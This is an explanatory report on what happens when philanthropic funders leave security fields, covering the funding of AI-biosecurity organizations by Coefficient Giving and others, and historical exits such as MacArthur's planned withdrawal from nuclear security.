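# Funder exits and what replaces them in security-focused philanthropy

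## Who pays for AI-biosecurity work and what counts as a funder exit

Private donors pay for much of the nonprofit work on nuclear weapons, pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI. These fields are small, and one or two foundations have at times supplied a large share of their private money. A *funder exit* occurs when a funder stops supporting a field, or part of it, for reasons other than one grantee's performance. Organizations that depended on the money must then find another funder, shrink or close.

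*AI-biosecurity organizations* are nonprofits and university groups that work on biological threats that AI may worsen or help to counter. They depend on few donors in this way. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, give the usual reasons to worry about these threats. Bioengineering is getting cheaper and AI models are getting better at biology, so a small team may soon be able to do what once required a state weapons program. Physical defenses also improve more slowly than software.

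### What the organizations do

The nonprofit SecureBio, for example, builds tests of whether an AI model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. It also works on safeguards for models that cross a danger threshold, according to its *AI and Biotechnology Risks*. SecureBio reports that in 2025 its staff presented to export-control policymakers and to the US government staff who work on biological standards for AI.

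Another line of work is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies sell it by mail order, and a customer could in principle order the parts of a dangerous virus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) began with nuclear weapons and now also has a biosecurity program. It has worked with the World Economic Forum on the Common Mechanism, a tool that DNA sellers can use to check orders for the building blocks of dangerous pathogens.

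SecureBio also tries to detect outbreaks early by sequencing genetic material to look for unnoticed pathogens. Blueprint Biosecurity works on respirators and far-UVC, ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in shared rooms. Other groups work on policy. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter in which groups concerned with global catastrophic biological risks report on their own work, describes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advising the British government and the Council on Strategic Risks leading congressional staff through a hypothetical attack made possible by AI.

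Hardly any of this work has a natural customer, because the benefit of preventing an outbreak is spread across everyone and nobody is charged for it. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, quotes a former senior US policymaker who said that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." The guide is meant to persuade philanthropists, and the remark is too strong, since governments do pay for some of the work. But their support can be small. The unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against such weapons, has four staff and $2.2 million a year, by Scharfman and Strahle's account.

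### The forms the money takes

Two organizations with the same income can be in very different positions, depending on what their payers allow them to do with it.

*General operating support* is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes one of $264,000 to the MIT Media Lab titled "General Support". Such grants pay for accounting, rent, costs between projects, and work that no outsider thought to ask for.

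A *restricted grant* pays for one project. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records $3.43 million for SecureBio's early-warning program to expand sequencing and develop detection methods. SecureBio could not simply move that money to its AI tests if they ran short of funds.

A *contract* can be large and reliable, but it buys a service that the payer has specified. SecureBio belongs to a group of organizations that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission chose the questions. SecureBio lists its duties as supplying existing tests, writing new ones where coverage has gaps, checking their quality against the performance of human experts, and building the software that runs them.

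*In-kind support* is help given as computing credits, model access or staff time. In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and two AI companies promised up to £200 million more. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share contains no cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. This support is valuable to a laboratory that needs to run models all day, but the laboratory can't use it to pay a virologist's salary.

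### Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving are three names for two closely linked organizations that fund this field. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplies the money. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's staff find, investigate and recommend the grants. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older grant records use that name. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

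Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, deliberately stayed separate from Good Ventures. When it announced its new name, it explained that it had always meant to advise other donors once it could handle Good Ventures' giving at full scale (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It turned its program areas into funds that other donors can join, and some have. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $200 million from them out of a total of over $1 billion, or roughly a fifth. These shares cover all of the organization's work, from malaria to farm animals, and the share within biosecurity may be quite different.

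The distinction matters for exits because either party can leave. Good Ventures could stop paying for a topic while Coefficient Giving's staff continued to recommend grants in it to other donors. But the staff could not make up the loss by moving other donors' money into the topic. Open Philanthropy warned that its donors have their own causes and limits, and that treating their dollars as interchangeable would do them a disservice. An organization that names Coefficient Giving as its funder therefore probably depends indirectly on what Tuna and Moskovitz want to support.

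AI-biosecurity work depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its fund page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, reports more than 140 grants and more than $260 million given since the work began, about five years before COVID-19. That total looks out of date. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a Coefficient Giving post from about September 2026, puts the biosecurity grants at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in 2026 so far, which would leave only about $15 million for all earlier years. But a commenter on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 estimate, had found $191 million in the grants database by February of that year. The true total is probably above $400 million. The 2024 estimate names four funders that concentrate on catastrophic biological risks and spend at least $1 million a year on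 them. Together they gave about $43 million a year, of which $30 million, or 70%, came from Open Philanthropy. The author spent about 40 hours on the estimate, under contract to Open Philanthropy, and had little confidence in the details. He or she struggled to find any work explicitly on AI and biology without support from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. That funder was usually Open Philanthropy. Other donors may have grown since, but Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown fivefold, so a large fall in its share seems unlikely.

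Governments spend vastly more than foundations on biosecurity in the broad sense. The same estimate puts US government spending at $24.3 billion in 2023, and its author guessed that governments also provide most of the money against catastrophic biological risks. The 70% is a share of philanthropic funding only. Among private funders, Sentinel Bio supported the AI-biosecurity policy work of NTI, RAND and Johns Hopkins in 2026, according to the July newsletter. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* reports that the foundation gave $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team that will study whether AI models' benchmark scores match real ability in the laboratory. SecureBio has a project grant from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model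 Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These private sums are small compared with $150 million in well under a year. Some money that appears separate also comes from Coefficient Giving, which has funded Blueprint Biosecurity to make its own grants.

### Three kinds of exit, and some things that are not exits

Funders leave in different ways, and the differences decide how much time a grantee has.

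In a *planned withdrawal*, the funder announces its exit in advance and leaves over a period of years, usually with final grants. The MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security this way. In a *collapse*, the funder stops without notice because it loses its money or its legal existence. The best-known example is the FTX Future Fund, whose money came from the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange. In a *narrowing*, the funder leaves some sub-areas but stays in the wider field, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

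Most endings of support are not funder exits. When a three-year grant ends on schedule, the funder has done what it agreed to do, and the recipient can ask for another. A funder that drops a grantee for poor work will often give the money to someone better at the same job, so the field loses nothing. A funder can also pause applications without leaving the field. Coefficient Giving closed its call for biosecurity proposals on May 11, 2026, and said in its *Request for Proposals* that it did not know when it would open another. It still accepted ideas by email, with a high bar, and was on track to more than double its biosecurity grants that year.

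One way to tell these apart is to imagine that a new organization, as good as any the funder has backed, asks for money to do the same work. The funder has exited if it would refuse the request regardless of quality, both now and when the pause is over. Outsiders rarely know at the time whether it would. A funder can let grants lapse one by one without announcing it, and its grantees may recognize the exit only a year or two later.

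A funder can narrow its giving without cutting its budget. Suppose a fund gives away $60 million a year, $10 million of it for policy work, and then closes its policy program and moves the $10 million to respirators. Its annual report shows no change in total giving, but every policy group it supported has lost that funder. A funder can also narrow its giving while its budget grows. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote, in the post that announced the record sums, that the team expected to keep refusing many good proposals in favor of its most important bets.

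A "part of a field" should mean an area in which several organizations do recognizably the same work and draw on the same funder. If it meant something much smaller, every funder could be said to exit something every year as its tastes shift. And if only one group ever pursued an idea, nobody could distinguish the end of support for the idea from the end of support for the group. A cut from $10 million to $4 million is not an exit, because a new organization could still apply for funding.

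The other case is a government that cancels awards it has already signed. In early 2025, turmoil at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, halted the work of Development Innovation Ventures, a USAID program that tests and expands low-cost ways to improve health and incomes in poor countries. The program was also the largest grantee in a $150 million Open Philanthropy scheme to support other grantmakers, but this private money did not protect it. Cancellations count as an exit when a government cancels awards across a whole subject because its priorities have changed, but not when it cancels one award because the recipient committed fraud.

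A canceled government award is harder to classify. If the government is still solvent and keeps funding other work in the field, the cancellation is a very abrupt narrowing, though it feels like a collapse to the recipient, who gets no warning and no final grant. The distinction matters because a group with a canceled award can appeal, go to court or hope for the next budget. After a real collapse, there may be nobody left to ask, and the bankrupt donor's lawyers may want money back. A solvent funder that quit an entire field overnight would fit none of the three kinds of exit.

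### Keystone funders, replacement funding and runway

The damage an exit does depends partly on who else relied on the same funder. A *keystone funder* is one that many organizations in a field depend on at once, so its exit harms the whole field. A large funder is not necessarily a keystone funder. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, spent about $370 million a year on biosecurity by the 2024 estimate, more than ten times Open Philanthropy's figure, but its exit would barely affect AI-biosecurity organizations because it funded other work. Open Philanthropy's grantees included SecureBio, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. If Open Philanthropy left, they would all be seeking money from the same few remaining donors at the same time.

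They would be looking for *replacement funding*, which is money from another source for the same work the departed funder supported. New money in the field is not enough. Britain's £100 million will go to a new, independent nonprofit, and it will count as replacement funding for existing groups only if the nonprofit hires them or takes over their tasks. Hewlett's grant funds work on a subject close to SecureBio's, but it pays a different team.

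How long an organization can search for new funding depends on its *runway*, the time it can keep operating on its reserves and assured income. Donor restrictions can shorten the runway for much of its work. Suppose an organization spends $250,000 a month, has $2 million in the bank and can count on another $1 million. Without restrictions, the $3 million would last twelve months. If donors restricted $1.2 million of it to an outbreak-detection project that costs $50,000 a month, that project could run for two years, but everything else, at $200,000 a month, would have $1.8 million and stop after nine months. A gift of $1 million in computing credits would extend those nine months only by replacing money the organization already planned to spend on computing.

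## Why foundations leave security and catastrophic-risk funding

Foundations usually leave a field because of an internal change. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) surveyed members of Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and nonprofits. Foundations that had stopped funding an area most often cited a change in their finances, leadership or priorities. Some cited political change or a strategy that no longer looked likely to work. Only 17 foundations completed the survey, far too few to rank the reasons, but most of the same reasons appear in past exits from nuclear and biological security.

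### Strategies that reach their end

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation took up nuclear security in 2008 because it saw a political opening. Four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world without nuclear weapons the year before, and Barack Obama, who had taken an interest in the subject as a senator, was about to become president. Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, with more than half the money going to five organizations, and stopped in 2014. These figures come from ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation that Hewlett commissioned as it left.

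Hewlett always meant the initiative to be temporary, but it set no end date at the start and extended the work in 2011. Some grantees and fellow funders had not understood that it would end. The other funders called the exit "abrupt and opaque". Hewlett had spent years persuading them to coordinate, then decided to leave without consulting them. It did increase its grants for strengthening organizations in 2014 to prepare the field for its departure.

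ORS Impact's evaluators interviewed 35 people and analyzed 720 reports by grantees and program officers. They credited the initiative with helping to build the campaign for New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and with a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors. It had also built expertise in Turkey and Brazil, where hardly anyone had worked on nuclear policy before. The evaluators could not say who would pay for the work in those two countries next, or who would coordinate the field. Their praise deserves some caution, because Hewlett was the client, 15 of the interviewees were its grantees, and the evaluators chose not to judge whether the initiative had succeeded. The complaints about the exit are easier to believe because they appear in a report Hewlett paid for.

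Some of the coordination outlasted the initiative. In the initiative's last years, Hewlett joined four other funders to start N Square, a joint fund for new approaches to nuclear risk. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) reports that Hewlett also used the evaluation when it planned later exits. Hewlett's Cyber Initiative, on computer security policy, ran for ten years and closed with its own final evaluation, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023).

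The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation left biosecurity more or less on schedule. According to the foundation, its program ran from 2000 to 2010 and spent $44.1 million. Paula Olsiewski, a program director at Sloan, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that the foundation typically funds an area for ten years and then moves on. The program supported a landmark report on which biological experiments are too dangerous to go unsupervised, and Interpol's training for police on bioterrorism. It also worked on screening DNA orders, as NTI does today.

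Sloan reports that US government spending on biodefense rose by more than 2,000% over the same decade, and credits its own program with drawing attention to the threat. The anthrax attacks of 2001 are a much more likely cause of most of that increase.

Olsiewski said that many of Sloan's grantees were still working on biosecurity three years after the foundation left the field. Sloan's most prominent grantee, a center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The hospital group seems to have kept the center going after Sloan left. In the annual report of the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC (2011), the director thanked Sloan but credited the hospital group's chief executive with making all of the center's work possible.

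The rest of the field had no such host, and foundation money for it nearly disappeared. After Sloan left, GiveWell knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated biosecurity program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. It spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011, roughly a third of what Sloan had spent on it in an average year. The Carnegie Corporation (2009) had put more than $11.5 million into bioweapons work, but by 2013 both it and MacArthur had left. Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity only around 2015.

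### Unfavorable reviews and new presidents

Sometimes a foundation reviews its work and concludes that it can't reach its goal. The Skoll Global Threats Fund closed its program on conflict in the Middle East after a few years, saying it was unlikely to have a measurable effect in the near term. Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017) objects that anyone could have known this at the outset, given how old the conflict was. Its author was a friend of the man who ran the program, and mentions that he gave a different account of why it closed. The negotiations that ended Colombia's war with the FARC guerrillas took four years, and the negotiators probably had little to show a donor until the last year. MacArthur's review of its nuclear work also found no clear path to its goals in the time it had allowed.

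A review of this kind depends heavily on the targets that the foundation chose. Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets in seven years. One was US adoption of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and some of ORS Impact's interviewees thought Hewlett kept it after the political chance had passed. Program officers judged that more than 80% of grants had met their targets, but the evaluators doubted that grantees' reports were candid, since a grantee that admits failure may lose its funding. A board that saw only these scores could easily close a program because of a Senate vote that no grantee could have changed, or keep a weak program because its grantees write good reports.

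New presidents also end programs. Julia Stasch inherited 18 programs when she took over the MacArthur Foundation in 2014. She wanted a few large efforts with end dates, and when she left in 2019 the foundation was winding down 13 areas of work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. She kept nuclear security, which at first helped the field, but she made it one of the efforts with an end date.

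A foundation may keep an existing program after a new president arrives. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017) describes an unnamed foundation whose new leaders wanted to end an initiative after five years to make room for their own ideas. Outside evaluators recommended staying, and the leaders kept a smaller version focused on what was working.

### Donors who change course and foundations that close

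Founders and their families can leave without a review or a stated reason. In September 2001 the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which funded environmental causes and work against the spread of nuclear weapons, suddenly announced that it was dissolving and that its $400 million would go to three new foundations run by the founder's descendants. Employees heard the press release on the day it went out, according to *Lost foundation*, an article in the local weekly The Hook. When the article appeared about six months later, the family still would not say what the new foundations would fund. The reason for the split remains unknown, but former employees, who spoke anonymously because their severance pay depended on silence, guessed that the heirs wanted to support different things or thought the staff had too much control.

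The foundation collapsed, but its money was intact and it promised to honor its existing commitments. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which publishes the Doomsday Clock, lost its third-largest funder, a source of $300,000 over two years. Its publisher expected that replacing the money would take a while. George Perkovich, the foundation's expert on nuclear proliferation, took a job at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace within months.

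Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, gave his Global Threats Fund $100 million in 2009 to work on climate change, pandemics, water, nuclear proliferation and the Middle East. NonProfit PRO's *Dr. Larry Brilliant Joins Jeff Skoll to Combat Global Challenges* mentions that more money might follow. The fund closed at the end of 2017 after spending the $100 million. Giving Evidence inferred that Skoll would have refilled it if he had thought it was making progress, but that is a guess, and the fund described itself as having a limited life. A lack of money is a poor explanation, because the Skoll Foundation and its sister fund still held about $1.75 billion at the end of 2024.

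The closing was orderly. According to the Skoll Foundation's *About Financials*, the pandemic and climate work became independent organizations, and the peace and security work returned to the foundation. Cheney (2021), in *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs*, reports that the foundation later made pandemic prevention part of one of its five priorities. Ending Pandemics, the independent organization for disease surveillance, moved to the University of Arizona in 2025 with a $5 million gift from the Skoll Foundation for a training program and a professorship, according to the university's *$5M Skoll Foundation gift will help protect communities from future pandemics* (2025). The original donor was still supporting the organization more than seven years after the spin-off.

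Some foundations plan their closure years in advance. The Winston Foundation for World Peace gave nearly $15 million to international-security projects and closed in August 1999, after seven years of winding down. Its director said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years* (1999) that the board thought the money could do more if spent in the years after the Cold War. Closures like this may become more common. Behrens and Gordillo cite an estimate that 19% of family foundations created between 2010 and 2014 plan to spend everything, against 3% of those created before 1970. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) reports that one motive is the fear that later generations will ignore the donor's wishes.

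Political or reputational harm is the hardest cause to document, because a foundation that leaves to escape criticism gains little by admitting it. Security funders do attract criticism. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* accuses the leading ones of paying for a highly politicized agenda. Critics accused the Jones Foundation of scare tactics over a 1996 book on synthetic hormones co-written by its director, though nothing connects that dispute to the foundation's dissolution five years later. Moskovitz did cite this kind of harm among his reasons for Good Ventures' narrowing in 2024.

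### Why security groups are especially exposed

Any charity can lose a funder in these ways, but a security group has less evidence to defend itself with than a hospital charity, which can count its patients. After years without a biological attack, a board can't tell whether its grantees prevented one or nobody tried. Olsiewski observed that public concern rises after an attack, as it did after the anthrax letters, and that political pressure to act fades after several quiet years.

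Governments also make most of the decisions that matter. In American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010), written just after New START was signed, a former MacArthur grantmaker noted that diplomats negotiate the treaties and governments control the bomb material, so an observer may well ask whether foundations can make enough difference to justify their time. Even when a treaty passes, nobody can tell how much one grant contributed. Governments move slowly, while a typical grant lasts one to three years. The head of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s, and that it can be unrealistic to expect dramatic change within five to ten years.

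The third difficulty is that few donors share the risk. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimates that private philanthropy spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues. A handful of foundations can supply a sum that small, so a few exits can remove much of it. MacArthur, Hewlett, Carnegie, Skoll and the Ploughshares Fund started N Square because they saw the field as "small, siloed, and shrinking" (N Square, *A New Kind of Initiative*). By the end of 2023, Hewlett and MacArthur had ended their nuclear programs, and Skoll had closed its Global Threats Fund and moved the nuclear work elsewhere. Each departure gives the remaining funders more reason to worry about becoming the last donor.

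### Whether leaving can be right

A foundation has a limited budget, so money it commits to one field is unavailable to others. MacArthur's current president, John Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation that never ends a program can't respond to new problems or support new people. If the money would do more good elsewhere, continuing to fund existing grantees out of loyalty means doing less good overall.

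Permanent support can also harm recipients. Toma, who has long worked among nuclear funders, writes of "philanthropic life-support", in which a sole funder gives an organization enough to survive but too little to do its job well. Funders keep such grantees out of pride, inertia or friendship. She once closed an organization, and thought some nuclear groups should merge or shut after MacArthur left. A funder Kibbe interviewed admitted to a long, poor record of staying on as the last donor to groups it had helped create.

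Foundations can most easily justify leaving a field when other funders have entered it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy has published an account of a family foundation that closed partly because other donors had become active in areas where it was once the major funder. That foundation did not work on security, and few security funders could point to similar growth in support from other donors.

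The main objection is that a field loses more than grants when a keystone funder leaves. Specialists who lose their jobs move to other subjects, the young people who would have succeeded them never start, and when new money arrives five years later, there is nobody to hire. Toma predicted with very high confidence that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. She was urging new donors to enter the field at the time, which gave her a reason to stress the danger. Governments may also lose a source of new policies. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) argues that officials are too busy to think up new policies, and that grant-funded outsiders conceived nearly every big success in arms control. The post opens with a warning about its author's conflicts of interest.

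Both arguments can be sound, and which is stronger depends on how much the foundation gains by moving and how much the field loses. Suppose a foundation spends $4 million a year on a field and could do 25% more good per dollar elsewhere. Moving the money gains the equivalent of $1 million a year. If the exit scatters specialists who would cost $10 million to replace, the move takes ten years to pay for itself. If other funders keep the specialists employed, the move is a net gain from the start.

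Much depends on whether someone else hires them, and past cases vary. Perkovich found work at once, but he was the Jones Foundation's best-known expert. Sloan's center had a hospital group behind it. Hewlett's grantees in Turkey and Brazil had neither fame nor an obvious second funder. In one case Kibbe describes, staff expected an initiative to last ten years, but the board ended it after five, and only two of its ten grantees could continue the work as planned. But according to the MacArthur Foundation's final evaluation, many core nuclear groups improved their finances during the foundation's last grants. "Irreversible" therefore looks too strong as a general prediction. However, these accounts cover organizations, which can survive while their best people leave, so they may well leave out the damage Toma had in mind.

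### What research recommends to funders that leave

The advice to departing funders is fairly uniform. They should give early notice, make a generous and flexible final grant, and help their grantees find other funders.

GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013) says that how well an exit goes depends largely on when and how well the funder communicates. The MacArthur Foundation's internal guidance allows two to three years to carry out an exit. The grantees Kibbe interviewed wanted to hear even earlier, while the foundation was still deciding. Nearly everyone she interviewed, including funders, thought a foundation should plan its exit when it enters a field, but virtually none of the funders had done so. At one foundation, staff learned of the board's decision three weeks before they were due to meet all of their grantees at a conference.

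In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, foundations most often reported giving two to three years' warning before an exit, while nonprofits were more likely to report a year or less. About two thirds of the foundations had a formal exit plan, and nearly all of those believed that grantees had contributed to it, but none of the nonprofits said they had contributed to one. The survey could not match nonprofits to the foundations that had left them, so the two groups may be describing different exits, but a funder that thinks it has been clear should probably still check.

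Kibbe found that funders and grantees were most satisfied when the final grant was large and flexible, because the grantee could spend it on whatever the transition required. But funders and nonprofits in the survey agreed that general operating support was the hardest money to replace, so a generous final grant can postpone the shortage without reducing it. The funders in Kibbe's study advise reducing support in steps over several years, which at least forces a grantee to start adjusting while it still has some funding.

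Helping grantees find replacement funders has the weakest record. Fundraising consultants disappointed several of the funders Kibbe interviewed, and some had done better by recruiting new donors themselves. Five foundations in the survey had helped grantees look for money, four of them through personal introductions. Two that gave follow-up interviews said the search was difficult and did not always succeed. It is probably harder still in a field with only a handful of donors.

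The evidence behind this advice is thin. Kibbe interviewed 19 people, whom she found partly through one another's recommendations. She worked for the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which also commissioned Behrens and Gordillo's survey and helped sponsor *Exit Strategies* (2017), the issue of The Foundation Review that included her article. Of the 407 organizations that received the survey, 43 completed it, and only 18 of those were nonprofits that had lost a funder. Nearly 80% of those 18 said that the exit had harmed their work, but nonprofits with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, as the researchers point out. Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman (2017), in *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives*, conclude from a national scan that an exit can leave grantees stronger, but they do not show how often this happens.

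None of these studies compares similar grantees that were treated differently, so nobody knows how much a longer notice period or a larger final grant improves the odds of survival. The case for longer notice is mostly arithmetic. A group that needs a year to find a new funder but has nine months of funding left will run out of money first, however good its work is.

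## MacArthur's planned withdrawal from nuclear security

MacArthur documented its exit from nuclear security in unusual detail. It published the review that preceded its decision, described its final grants while it was making them, and then paid evaluators to ask grantees how they were coping. In 2022, Alexandra Toma forecast how much money the field would lose, and enough has happened since to check it.

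The MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades when it relaunched the work in 2015, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The new program was one of Julia Stasch's time-limited efforts, which MacArthur called Big Bets. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur wanted the treaties and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons to be stable by 2025 and governments to agree on the materials by 2030. By June 2020, the program had made 228 grants to 88 organizations, worth $100.8 million (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020, *Nuclear Challenges*).

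The timing was bad because Donald Trump won the presidency less than a year after MacArthur's board approved the program, and in 2018 he took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran. MacArthur began spending more on defending existing agreements in 2017 and stopped funding work on India and Pakistan, but it kept its targets.

Gienapp and colleagues at the consultancy ORS Impact gathered evidence for the review between May 2019 and June 2020. They credited grantees with contributing to several decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American research into running submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But the treaties and institutions were considerably weaker than in 2015, and the evaluators saw no clear path to either target.

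At the end of 2020 MacArthur decided to stop funding nuclear work, and it told its grantees by email in February 2021. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he hadn't expected the decision and wasn't sure anyone else he knew in the field had either. MacArthur's nuclear program, a "Big Bet", was always meant to be temporary, but it ended earlier than planned.

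The foundation then committed about $30 million in final grants, which it called the capstone. Kalionzes and Schlater, two of its program officers, said MacArthur would make its last grant decisions in June 2022 and its last payments at the end of 2023, and the remaining projects would finish by mid-2024. Grantees had almost three years between the email and the last payments.

### Whether the review justified the exit

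Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, writing for the foundation about 2021, gave this missing path as its reason for leaving.

Critics reply that the evaluators judged one strategy against two dated targets, and that MacArthur then left the whole field. In its summary of the review, the foundation itself warned against misusing the findings as an assessment of the wider nuclear field or of grantees' work in general. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, complain that the foundation stopped altogether when it could have publicly adjusted its objectives. Both work for PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization that also funds nuclear work.

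The criticism is mostly right, though it can make the program sound narrower than it was. MacArthur's grants also supported work on Congress, relations with Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the review covered a good part of what the field did. The evaluators found that grantees could do useful, modest things, such as keeping experts and officials from rival countries talking, but could not change the direction of events. A foundation might respond by setting more modest targets or by deciding that its money would do more good elsewhere. The review did not compare nuclear grants with grants for anything else, so it could not show which response was better.

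Something besides the review was probably decisive. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, which urges donors to replace some of MacArthur's money, attributed the exit to internal politics and changing priorities at the foundation. The commenter offered no proof, but the timing is consistent with that explanation. Emma Belcher, who had led MacArthur's nuclear program, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, which makes grants to reduce nuclear dangers. Neither Stasch nor Belcher was still at the foundation when the board made its decision.

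Some people thought MacArthur was right to leave. Another commenter, who worked for SoGive, said the group had consulted experts when it considered funding nuclear work. Most of the experts agreed that donors should fill the gap, which isn't surprising, since several worked for organizations that depend on such donations. A minority thought that MacArthur had spent a lot and achieved too little, and that its departure might make room for new ideas.

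### What the final grants paid for

MacArthur divided most of the capstone money among four purposes. The sums below and the evaluators' ratings of how far each part met its goals come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The evaluators rank "some progress" below "mixed progress".

| Part | Purpose | Money | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
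| Cultivate | Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to fight climate change | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Preserve | Give core organizations flexible support | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

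About $4 million more went to grants outside the four parts.

The core organizations received an average of $1.28 million each, to use as they chose. They included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Two organizations found uses for their awards that an ordinary project grant probably would not have allowed. One used its multi-year award to persuade an individual donor to match it, Chang and colleagues report. Another proposed to put its final award into an endowment that would permanently fund a nuclear policy fellowship.

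The other three parts together received $12.9 million, so MacArthur spent about as much on new people and new lines of work as on keeping the core organizations going. It reasoned that a more diverse field would do better in future policy debates and raise money more easily. This reasoning had some basis, since the evaluators found that the same people had led the field for decades. But new work usually takes several years to attract its own donors, and MacArthur was about to leave. The evaluators noted that two years gave the deterrence researchers little time for rigorous research. In the climate part, many environmental organizations and funders still opposed nuclear power.

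The capstone also left out many former grantees. The MacArthur Foundation counts 52 capstone grants, so at least 36 of the 88 earlier recipients got nothing. Some, such as groups working on India and Pakistan, had probably lost their support in 2017. MacArthur's annual giving also fell, from about $18 million under the Big Bet to about $10 million under the capstone, so the field began to lose money well before the last payment.

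### How the grantees fared

ORS Impact also carried out the final evaluation. Between December 2022 and July 2024, its team spoke to 68 people in 62 interviews, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders.

All ten core organizations had taken steps to raise new money, and nearly half had found some. The others mostly used MacArthur's flexible support to prepare for fundraising. Most of the ten, including some that had found new donors, doubted they could keep operating as before. A couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

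"Nearly half" of ten is probably four organizations, and the evaluators counted replacement funding of any amount. A group that lost $400,000 a year and found $50,000 would qualify. The result therefore shows that core organizations could find new donors within three years, but not that those donors replaced much of MacArthur's funding.

The harm to each organization depended partly on MacArthur's share of its budget. Tierney told Inside Philanthropy in early 2024 that his center was very stable and would adjust. Other leaders said MacArthur's share of their budgets was too small for its loss to threaten them. Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin*, was grateful for the three years' notice but said the wind-down "will prove and is proving disruptive."

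A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million on bringing in new people, so some of that investment was being lost before the program had finished. These remarks are the most direct evidence on Toma's prediction of a brain drain. They suggest she was right that people would leave, but a few anecdotes can't show whether the loss was massive.

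MacArthur commissioned the evaluation, and its grantees had reasons to be polite to the foundation. Tierney said his center was staying in touch with MacArthur in case it reconsidered. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, had encouraged such hopes by saying he was confident the foundation would work on peace and security again in some form.

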